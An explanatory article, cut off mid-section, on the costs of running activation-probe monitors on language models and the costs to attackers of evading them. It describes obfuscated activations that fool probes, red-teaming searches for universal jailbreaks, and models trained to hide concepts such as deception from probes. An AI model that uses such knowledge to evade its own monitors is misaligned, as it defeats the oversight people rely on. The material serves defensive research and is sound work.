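# The cost of evading activation monitors and the cost of hardening them

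## What activation monitors are and what each side pays

An activation monitor is a detector that scores a language model's internal state for some behaviour or concept, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. Companies that serve large models to the public have turned to these monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough, and running a second language model on every conversation is expensive. Google has put activation monitors into public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around an activation monitor, which Anthropic tested on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

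Researchers have shown that someone who wants forbidden output can often get past the monitor with enough effort. An evasion that takes a week of expert work and yields a muddled answer is a less serious threat than one that takes ten minutes and works for everybody. Few companies, meanwhile, will keep a defence switched on if it doubles the cost of serving the model.

### From activations to a decision

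A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, that represents the token in its context. These lists are called activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses a toy model with three neurons to explain how activations can indicate what a text is about. If the activations for many texts about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35], that list defines a direction in three-dimensional space, and a new text whose activations lie close to that direction is probably about cats.

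A probe is a small classifier that finds such a direction from labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues collected prompts, labelled each one 1 (an attack) or 0 (harmless), ran them through Gemini and saved the activations from a layer near the middle. The simplest probe they tested multiplies the activations x of each token by a list of weights w, averages the results over the n tokens of the prompt, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ:

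score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Training adjusts w and b to bring the scores as close as possible to the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. More elaborate probes replace the average with a maximum or a weighted average, or apply a small neural network before averaging.

The labels need care. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training examples for a probe meant to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do real damage. The first batch relied on a few telltale words, so they changed the procedure. They also discarded ambiguous cases and examples that a simple word count could classify, since a probe trained on the latter might have learned only the words.

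To turn a score into a decision, the operator chooses a threshold. When a score exceeds it, the system blocks the request, sends it to a more expensive check or alerts a person.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A monitor's recall is hard to interpret without its false positive rate, because both depend on the threshold. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones. The operator raises the threshold until only 10 of the harmless requests score above it, which is a false positive rate of 1%. If 30 of the harmful requests still score above it, recall is 60% at that rate. A lower threshold that flags 50 harmless requests might catch 42 of the harmful ones, so recall would be 84% at a 5% false positive rate.

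On real data, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, while the best language model doing the same job caught 55%. If 100 out of a million requests were harmful, a monitor with that probe's figures would catch 43 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless requests.

Many papers report a different measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the bad cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.922, but none of the 38 bad cases were caught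 at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Gao had planned for at least 40 bad cases and calls the evidence insufficient, so the result is a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate of the catch rate.

Gao calculates that if a harmless task gives the monitor ten independent chances to raise an alarm, a 5% false alarm rate per chance becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, per task. Gao also calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. The same formula gives 299 examples for a 1% limit.

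### Obfuscated activations

A probe can miss forms of a behaviour that are absent from its training data. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a model may represent cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor in different directions, and a probe may have picked up only one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found something similar for deception, even though nobody in their experiment was trying to evade the probes. The best single probe improved detection by 0.032 AUROC, while matching a probe to each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The researchers picked the matches after seeing the results, so the larger figure is an upper bound.

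An attacker can look for such gaps deliberately. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "obfuscated activations" for internal states that a monitor scores as harmless even though the model is doing what the monitor should detect. As the 2024 version of the paper explains, these activations must look inconspicuous and still produce the behaviour. This is possible when many regions of the activation space lead to the same behaviour and the monitor covers only some of them. A linear probe is especially vulnerable because it reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, so very different internal states can receive the same one.

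The experiments suggest that these regions are widespread. In one case, a harmfulness probe's recall fell from 100% to 0% while the attack still worked 90% of the time. Some probe designs resisted evasion better than others, though. On a complex task, evasion also lowered the quality of the model's work, a loss that Bailey and colleagues call an obfuscation tax.

### What the defender pays

The defender's first costs come before any request arrives. Kramár and colleagues used only 3,175 training examples, but cybersecurity experts curated many of them. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate data. When they trained a probe on very long inputs, the training cost rose 22-fold. Testing is another fixed cost, and may well be the larger one. Anthropic's system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, in which people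 attack a system on the defender's behalf.

Running the monitor also adds compute to every request. A probe adds little, because the model has already computed the activations. Using a language model as the monitor could double the compute if it were as capable as the model it monitors.

False alarms cost money and goodwill. Kramár and colleagues, when choosing thresholds, weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system would have refused 0.05% of live queries, against 0.38% for an earlier version, and they count the earlier figure among the reasons that version was hard to deploy. Gao puts the trade-off into a formula that an operator could maximise when choosing a threshold:

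b × (share of bad cases caught) − c × (share of harmless cases flagged) − cost of running the monitor

Here b is the benefit of catching bad cases and c is the loss from flagging harmless ones. Both have to reflect how common each kind of case is, so where attacks are rare, c can outweigh b even if a single false alarm does little harm. Gao measures neither, so an operator would have to estimate both for its own service.

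The last item is capability cost, which arises when the defender changes the model itself, for instance through obfuscated adversarial training, so that its monitors keep working under attack. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards body NIST (2025) describes adversarial training in general as expensive and says it usually lowers accuracy on clean data. That judgement comes from predictive systems such as image classifiers, and the size of the loss may differ for language models.

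### What the attacker pays

An attacker first needs some access to the system. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or none and can at most send queries and see the outputs. For an activation monitor, white-box access means being able to read both the model's weights and the monitor. NIST calls access between these two gray-box. A common case would be someone who has downloaded an openly released model but cannot see the probe that a company runs on its own copy. Researchers use white-box tests to find the worst case for the defender. The effort an attack takes in these tests is best treated as a minimum, since an attacker with less access will usually have to work harder.

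The second cost is the search for a working evasion, measured in computing power, queries or working hours. In the red-teaming of Anthropic's system, testers made about 198,000 attempts over those 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions. The successful search took 30 hours, but an attacker deciding whether to begin cannot know which search will succeed. For that attacker, the average of 1,736 hours per find is more relevant, although it is very rough because it rests on a single find. The system also combined a probe with a separate classifier, so these hours do not measure the effort of evading a probe alone.

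The third cost is that evading a monitor often makes the model's answers worse, by an amount that varies widely between evasion methods.

### The cost per useful success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, offer a starting point for adding these costs up. They wanted to compare language models on ordinary tasks, and defined the cost of one correct answer as the expected cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If each attempt costs $1 and one in four works, a correct answer costs $4 on average. If no attempt can work, the cost is infinite. For an attacker the calculation needs two additions, the cost of the search, shared over all the uses of what it finds, and the quality of the result:

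cost per useful success = (search cost / number of uses + cost per use) / (success rate × quality of output)

Quality here ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the quality of the model's output without evasion. The search cost includes the attacker's one-time access costs.

In an invented example, a search costs $2,000, each use costs $1, half the uses succeed, and the output is 80% as good as normal. If the evasion is used once, it costs ($2,000 + $1) / (0.5 × 0.8), or $5,002.50 per useful success. The table, whose figures are all invented, adds two improvements to the defence, one that makes the search ten times as expensive and one that halves the quality of the output.

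| Number of uses | Starting case | Search cost × 10 | Quality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,002.50 | $50,002.50 | $10,005.00 |
| 100 | $52.50 | $502.50 | $105.00 |
| 10,000 | $3.00 | $7.50 | $6.00 |

If an evasion is used only once, raising the search cost tenfold is a far better defence than halving the quality. At 10,000 uses, it multiplies the attacker's total cost by only 2.5, because the search cost is spread over so many uses. Halving the quality doubles the total cost in every row. This is why defenders worry most about evasions that people can reuse. Cunningham and colleagues focus on "universal" jailbreaks, strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in a subject area. None of their testers found one that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Defenders also have some control over the number of uses,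 since an evasion stops working once the operator notices it and closes the gap.

Dividing by quality assumes that an answer half as good is half as useful, but for some purposes it is useless, as with a program that does not run. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a cut-off, counting a response as harmful only if it scored at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would.

The defender's fixed costs also spread over many requests, but the running cost and the number of false alarms grow with traffic, because the operator has to screen every request to find the few attacks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one request in a million is an attack and that screening costs a thousandth of a cent per request. The operator then spends $10 on screening for every attack. If it refuses 0.05% of requests, as in Anthropic's trial, it also turns away 500 requests for every attack,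 nearly all of them harmless.

### Relative and absolute cost

A defence can greatly increase the relative cost of an attack, meaning how many times more it takes than before, while the absolute cost in dollars or hours stays small. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. This example concerns model safeguards in general rather than activation monitors. Several hours of work will put off a casual user, but a determined group can easily spend that long, especially if it can reuse the jailbreak.

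Whether a cost is large also depends on the attacker's alternatives. Erol and colleagues compare each model with the cheapest way of getting the same answer, including human experts, and an attacker can make the same comparison. In the bottom row of the table, the costlier search raises the price of a useful success from $3.00 to $7.50. If another model with no monitor supplies equally good output for $5.00, the attacker will switch to it, and the defence will have added $2.00 to the attacker's costs.

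## What it costs to run an activation monitor

A probe takes very little compute to run. Responding to its flags and doing the engineering that makes it reliable on real traffic cost more.

### The cost of a single probe

A probe reuses the model's activations, so the only extra computing is the probe's own arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, a model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 16 billion operations per token. If that model has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, a linear probe on one layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. This takes about 8,200 operations per token, so the model does roughly two million times as much computing as the probe.

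A probe with a hidden layer of 512 units repeats that sum once for each unit and then combines the results, which takes about 4.2 million operations. The table compares these figures with those for a separate language model used as the monitor.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Linear probe on 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.0016% |
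| Probe with 512 hidden units | 4.2 million | 0.026% |
| Separate model, 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 12.5% |
| Separate model, 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 100% |

The rule of thumb leaves out some computation that grows with text length, so the probe's share of the total is even smaller on long texts.

Cunningham and colleagues did a similar calculation for Gemma 3 27B, an openly released Google model. They estimated that a linear probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They assumed 4,096 activations per layer, but *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,376 for this model. With that correction, the probe needs about 495,000 operations per token, still about 16,000 times fewer than the classifier.

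Some probes give more weight to the tokens that matter most. Kramár and colleagues showed how to run these probes without reprocessing the whole text each time a token arrives. The program keeps a running total of the weights and another of the weighted scores, and updates both with each new token, so the total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

The operation counts leave out the work of collecting the activations. Companies serve large models with software designed to get as many tokens per second as possible from each chip. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, a vendor's account of its own systems, reports that this software's optimisations make activations harder to collect. At 100 tokens per second, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would take about a year, and Goodfire had to adapt an open-source server to make the job practical.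 Goodfire was doing research on a very large model, but an operator that wants training data for a probe faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

Training a probe also takes storage. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations in the example above take up 8 kilobytes per token, or 8 gigabytes for a million-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues had stored a single layer's activations, so they could try many probe designs without rerunning Gemini. For a probe that uses every layer, storage and loading time grow with the number of layers. Kramár and colleagues note that Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing the activations during training instead.

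### Staged monitoring

Probes make more mistakes than the best language models on some kinds of input. Operators can get much of the accuracy of a language model at a fraction of the price if a cheap monitor screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the first check costs c1 per request, the second costs c2, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, then

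average cost per request = c1 + p × c2

Suppose a linear probe monitors every request to the 8-billion-parameter model and sends 5% of them to a second model of the same size. Monitoring then takes an average of 8,200 + 0.05 × 16 billion operations per token, or about 800 million. This adds 5% to the compute needed to run the model, while running the second model on all traffic would add 100%.

Nearly all of that 5% comes from the second check. The operator can therefore use a much bigger probe without increasing total compute if it passes on even slightly fewer harmless requests. Replacing the linear probe with the 512-unit one adds 4.2 million operations per token, which is offset if p falls by 0.026 percentage points, from 5% to 4.974%.

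Staging also lets some attacks through, because requests that the first monitor clears never reach the second. If the probe forwards 95% of attacks to the language model, and the language model catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The operator can lower the probe's threshold to forward more attacks, but this also raises p and therefore the running cost.

The deployed designs differ in which requests they pass on. Anthropic's system escalates every conversation that scores above a threshold. The system that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. It clears requests that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends only the rest to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens in stages, first using a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology.

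### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that designs that worked on ordinary prompts could fail almost completely on very long ones. Their long test prompts were mostly harmless code and often ran to around 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages the scores of all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. Averaging dilutes the scores of the harmful tokens, since a 100-token request makes up only one nine-thousandth of a prompt that long.

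An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better, missing 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Even if it gave each token of the request a thousand times the weight of any other token, the request would receive only about a tenth of the total weight.

Their first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a list y. The probe then scores every token in H separate ways, each with its own learned weights v, and adds up the highest score that any token reached in each:

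score = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + … + max(v_H·y)

Adding harmless text to a prompt can't dilute its maximum token score, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that happens to score high. When the researchers applied MultiMax scoring to a probe trained as an attention probe, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. For further tests, they chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages.

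| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe with MultiMax scoring | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Ten-token windows (chosen design) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Best design from automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
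| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column combines the errors on nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better than the chosen design but multiplied the training cost by 22. The chosen design's better architecture gave it most of the benefit of long-prompt training from short prompts alone.

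Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower weighted errors (2.04% and 2.21%) than any of Kramár and colleagues' probes, although the margins of error are wide. The probes clearly beat Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the three language models, which missed more than half of the long attacks. These results support a slightly weaker claim than the one Kramár and colleagues make in a caption, that their probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

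The researchers also automated part of the design work with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap between the starting design's error and the best achievable. It also arrived at MultiMax-like solutions by itself. Some of the apparent progress during the search came from lucky random starting points, and the researchers had to work hard to build a reliable test for the system to optimise. Even so, improving the architecture reduced error more than retraining the same design. Moving from the simple linear probe to the best architecture lowered the error by 3.9 percentage points, while choosing the best of 100 training runs lowered it by 0.8 on average, and typically by only 0.3.

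Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. To find good thresholds, the researchers started with a system that sends every request to Flash. They then used the probe alone to classify more and more requests at both ends of its score range, clearing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each step, they chose the end where saving a call to Flash added the least error. Sometimes the error fell because the probe correctly classified a request that Flash would have misclassified.

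The size of the savings is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues report in one place that 8% of requests reach Flash at the lowest-error setting, and in another that about 3% do. If all requests were equally long, the staging formula would make the system about 12 times cheaper than Flash alone at 8% and about 33 times cheaper at 3%. The one-fiftieth figure may be for a setting that uses Flash even less often. The researchers also plotted the results of different thresholds on the test data itself, and most of the error bars overlap.

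The chosen probe missed 42% of prompts that a language model had rewritten to get past a monitor, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Low-cost monitoring therefore screens ordinary misuse well but gives considerably less protection against someone who works at evading it.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

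Anthropic's 2025 system used two language models as monitors, one for the user's request and one for the answer, which added 23% to the compute needed to serve the model. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced it with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. That made evasion harder, but the classifier used a larger model to check answers and needed 50% more compute than the 2025 design. Next they put a smaller language model in front of it, and finally they replaced the smaller model with a linear probe.

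| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a "40x" saving for the final system relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the 2025 design, the saving is about 29x. If the 23% overhead also applies to the version of that design in the table, the final system adds about 0.8% to the cost of serving the model.

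The staging formula accounts for the last step well. In the third system, the smaller model costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the larger model costs 1 per request, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, because even a fairly small language model is expensive to run on every request. The probe brings c1 close to zero and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which cuts the average cost to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was. A newer second-stage model and better engineering had already cut the cost about threefold.

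The well-known comparison of refusal rates sets the new system's 0.05% against 0.38%, the published figure for the 2025 system. In the table above, where Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems they evaluated themselves, the 2025 design refuses 0.073%, so the improvement is about a third. The final system also refuses more requests than the one before it. The newer systems look clearly more secure than the 2025 design, but counts of one, two and five are too small to rank them against each other. The systems protected different Claude models, and the testers' rewards and questions also changed.

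A probe that checks an answer as the model writes it has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and a single false alarm can cut off a harmless conversation. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

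They also changed how the probe learns from its labels. Each label covers a whole conversation, but a conversation can begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. If the training data contains a harmful and a harmless conversation with the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. The new method instead weights the error at each token t by

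weight = exp(zₜ / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens)

where z is the averaged score before the program turns it into a probability, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

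The best version of this probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts. It did better than the small language model it later replaced and almost as well as the larger one. The probe uses activations from every layer, and versions that used fewer layers did worse. The extra computation inside the probe improved accuracy and added almost nothing to the cost of running it. The attackers were not trying to evade the probe, though, so the result does not show how much effort evading it takes.

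On the same recordings, a probe followed by the larger language model beat that model alone with a hundredth of the compute. On live traffic, where 5.5% of requests went to the larger model, the fraction is closer to one-eighteenth. A compute budget based on the laboratory figure would be less than a fifth of what the system needs.

### Probes that spend more on hard inputs

Oldfield and colleagues apply the idea of staging within a single probe. They start from a linear probe and add terms that multiply activations, first in pairs, then in groups of three, four and five. A pair term lets the probe respond to a combination of two activations even if neither signals harm alone.

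With 5,376 activations, a separate weight for every pair would require about 29 million weights, and every group of three about 155 billion. The researchers avoid this with a compressed form. At each degree k, the probe computes 64 weighted sums of the activations, raises each to the power k and adds the results up with further weights:

degree-k term = λ₁(u₁·z)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·z)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)ᵏ

Here z is the average of the activations over the whole prompt, and training sets the λ's and u's separately for each degree. The full five-degree probe has about 1.4 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

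The probe is trained one degree at a time, starting with the linear probe. Each new term is trained to correct the result while the earlier terms are kept fixed, so the operator can stop after any degree and still have a working classifier. When the probe runs in stages, it adds terms until the estimated probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.1, for example, it stops below 10% or above 90%. On Gemma 3 27B, this procedure often performed as well as the full probe while using, on average, only slightly more weights than the linear one.

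The full probe was modestly more accurate than the linear one. Across four language models, at the layers that had worked best in validation, its F1 score was between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and here runs from 0 to 100. The gain was larger for particular kinds of harm, such as requests for private information about individuals, where accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points.

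Oldfield and colleagues also compared their probes with language models on the same test set of harmful and harmless prompts. The full probe scored 88.5 and the linear probe 86.9. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 86.6, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 83.2 and Meta's Llama Guard 3, a model built for this kind of screening, 76.9. The researchers call the comparison preliminary. The probes were trained on data from the same collection as the test, while the language models were given a general instruction that had not been tuned much. The language models are also several generations old. The result shows only that a probe can compete with a language model when the operator has plenty of labelled examples similar to the prompts being screened.

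Stopping early saves little computation in absolute terms, because even the full probe needs only about 2.8 million operations per prompt, whereas Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion per token. The extra terms would be more valuable for settling doubtful cases that would otherwise go to a language model. Oldfield and colleagues mention adding a language model as a last stage, but did not measure how many calls to it their probe would save.

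### What false alarms cost

At a 1% false positive rate, ten million harmless requests a day produce 100,000 false flags. Their cost depends on how the operator handles them. If a second check by a language model costs a tenth of a cent, checking all 100,000 flags costs $100 a day. If people review them instead, at two minutes each and $30 an hour, the work takes about 3,300 hours and costs about $100,000 a day. Blocking every flagged request requires no review but turns away 100,000 harmless requests a day.

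The prices in that example are invented, but the gap between them is why operators have a language model check the requests a probe flags before refusing any. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, ten million requests a day would lead to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

The previous system, which used a small language model as its first stage, refused 0.036% of requests, or 3,600 a day, so the change to a probe adds 1,400 refusals a day. If the larger model again costs a tenth of a cent per check, the formula gives a daily computing cost of about $4,330 for the previous system and $550 for the new one. That saves about $3,780 a day, or $2.70 for each additional refusal. If refusing a harmless request costs the company more than that in lost business and complaints, the change loses money unless the new system's better detection makes up the difference. This assumes that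 all the additional refusals are mistakes, which the published rates cannot confirm.

Results from Kramár and colleagues show roughly how many more attacks a monitor misses when the operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms. When choosing thresholds in an earlier round of tests, they gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they eventually used. With that lower weight, the chosen design flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, which would mean 21,000 false flags on ten million requests instead of 70,000. But it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 10% of long ones instead of 3%.

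False alarms also affect some users more than others. At the final settings, the same probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, almost ten times the rate for ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more expensive monitor, flagged 14% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did. The average refusal rate across all traffic can look negligible even when the monitor regularly flags harmless requests from security staff and scientists, who may be among a company's better customers.

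The number of false alarms also depends on what the operator considers harmful. When Oldfield and colleagues tried their full probe on two collections of text from other sources, it flagged 8% of the harmless examples in one and 32% in the other. Many of the examples were crude or sexual, and the researchers thought flagging them was reasonable. But a company whose rules allow such material would consider these false alarms, and even the lower rate would mean 800,000 of them in ten million requests.

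## What evasion costs the attacker in task performance and access

An attacker who evades a monitor still needs a useful answer from the model. The difficulty of getting one depends on how much the evasion degrades the model's performance and on the attacker's access to the model and the monitor.

### An experiment with database code

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues first tested evasion on harmful requests and found that the model still gave harmful answers. Such answers are fairly easy for a model to produce, so they also tested a harder task, writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They trained monitors to detect when the model was doing this. Writing SQL is harmless, but it is easy to recognise, and a computer can check whether the code works.

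The model was the chat version of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers. It wrote one query for each of 210 questions, and a program ran every query on a test database and compared the results with the correct ones. Without evasion, the model answered 34.8% of the questions correctly.

Evasion across all layers cut the monitors' recall to nearly zero, and almost all of the answers still contained SQL. But the SQL was wrong more often, increasingly so as the attacker had to deceive the monitor on more layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlation between the number of layers and two outcomes. A correlation of −1 would mean that the outcome fell linearly as layers were added, and 0 would mean no linear trend.

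| Monitor | Correlation with correct code | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked autoencoder features | −0.88 to −0.77 | −0.25 to 0.33 |
| Linear probe on all autoencoder features | −0.92 to −0.80 | 0.34 to 0.71 |
| Linear probe on activations | −0.88 to −0.70 | −0.44 to 0.33 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | −0.82 to −0.57 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

As the number of layers grew, the attacker produced fewer working queries against all four monitors, but only one monitor clearly caught more of the SQL. With the other three, the defender's measurable gain was the damage to the attacker's code.

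The correlations show a consistent trend, but not the size of the loss. A fall from 34% to 30% could produce the same correlation as a fall from 34% to 5%. With 210 questions, two individual scores near this level must differ by about 9 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the evidence is the trend over many runs. Bailey and colleagues added layers from the first one upwards, so the runs with more layers also included later layers. The loss may therefore depend on which layers the monitor covers as well as on how many.

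### Monitors built on sparse autoencoders

Two of the four monitors use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept, such as SQL code. For activations x, the autoencoder computes

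features = g(W·x + b)

where W and b are learned weights and constants, and g sets every result below a learned threshold to zero. A second set of weights turns the features back into approximate activations, which lets training check that the features have kept most of the information.

The autoencoders in the experiment had about 16,400 features per layer. One monitor used 30 features per layer that the researchers had picked by hand for their connection with SQL. The other was a linear probe trained on all the features.

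The second design takes a lot of compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier, with 4,096 activations per layer, computing 16,384 features on each of 32 layers takes about 4.3 billion operations per token. That is 27% of the model's own computation, compared with 0.0016% for a linear probe on the same layers. A monitor that uses only 30 features per layer can skip the others, which lowers the figure to about 0.05%.

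Someone also has to train an autoencoder for every monitored layer. Bailey and colleagues used a published set made for the base version of Gemma-2-2b, because no complete set existed for any chat version of Gemma 2. A company with its own model would have to train the autoencoders itself.

The attacker lost slightly more accuracy evading the autoencoder monitors than evading the other two, but the researchers warn against drawing broad conclusions from one case. The hand-picked monitor was also erratic. One part of the paper reports its recall on ordinary SQL as 0% at a 1% false positive rate and 100% at 2%, while another part reports 91% at 1%. A slightly larger loss of accuracy for the attacker is a weak reason to use a quarter of the model's compute on monitoring.

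### Why hiding a behaviour could damage it

Evading a monitor could reduce task performance, an effect called an obfuscation tax, if the monitor relies on the same information that the model needs for the task. But if a linear probe measures activations along one direction, w, and the model's later layers use a perpendicular direction, u, to work out the query, an attacker can lower the probe's score without changing the activations along u.

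Now suppose the two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.8 (a cosine of 1 means they are identical). The smallest change that lowers the reading along w by one unit also lowers the reading along u by 0.8. A different change could keep the reading along u the same, but it would have to be 1/√(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.67 times as large and might disturb something else the task needs. Each additional direction the monitor covers leaves fewer ways to avoid changing u. If u is a combination of the monitored directions, changing their readings will generally change the reading along u too.

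Real models are more complicated than this sketch, but it fits the trend in the SQL experiment. It also fits Bailey and colleagues' suggestion that the loss is larger with autoencoders because autoencoder features may cover more of what the model uses to write SQL.

To find a more general limit, the same researchers tried to make a model's activations as different as possible from normal while preserving its output. The output was mostly incoherent by the time the altered activations differed from the originals as much as activations for two unrelated texts differ from each other (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). The researchers call this result tentative because a better search might find larger changes that preserve the output. The result suggests that there is a limit to how far activations can change, but fooling a monitor may require a much smaller change.

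### Why many tests would miss the tax

In the experiment, evasion had almost no effect on whether the answers contained any SQL. The researchers found the loss in performance only when they ran the code. Any yes-or-no test of whether the model produced the monitored behaviour can miss a decline in how well it did so.

A score near its maximum can also hide a loss in performance. If a grader gives full marks to every answer above a certain standard, a model that normally exceeds that standard by a wide margin can give much worse answers before its score drops. Bailey and colleagues chose SQL partly because their usual measure of harmful answers was close to its maximum, while SQL accuracy was 34.8% and could fall noticeably.

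By contrast, *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) trained models to evade probes and found their scores on general benchmarks largely unchanged. The two results are compatible, because general benchmarks mostly test skills unrelated to what the model is hiding. These models had learned to hide one named concept at a time, and doing so usually had little effect on probes for unrelated concepts. A model could therefore hide signs of deception and still do school mathematics as well as before, but its mathematics score would not show how well it could carry out a difficult deception while hiding those signs.

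McGuinness and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to sample texts involving deception or harm, which was the closest they came to testing whether evasion reduces task performance. The probabilities were similar whether or not the model was hiding the concept. This suggests that the model could still produce such text, but predicting a sample is much easier than completing a demanding task.

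The two studies also gave the attacker different powers. McGuinness and colleagues changed the model's weights, while the SQL experiment kept them fixed. Retraining may let a model learn another way to do the same work, so an attacker who can retrain it may lose less task performance by evading the monitor. Neither study tests this by comparing both kinds of attacker on the same task.

### Whether the tax shrinks in more capable models

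Jailbreaks in general can also make a model's answers worse, whether or not a monitor is present. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

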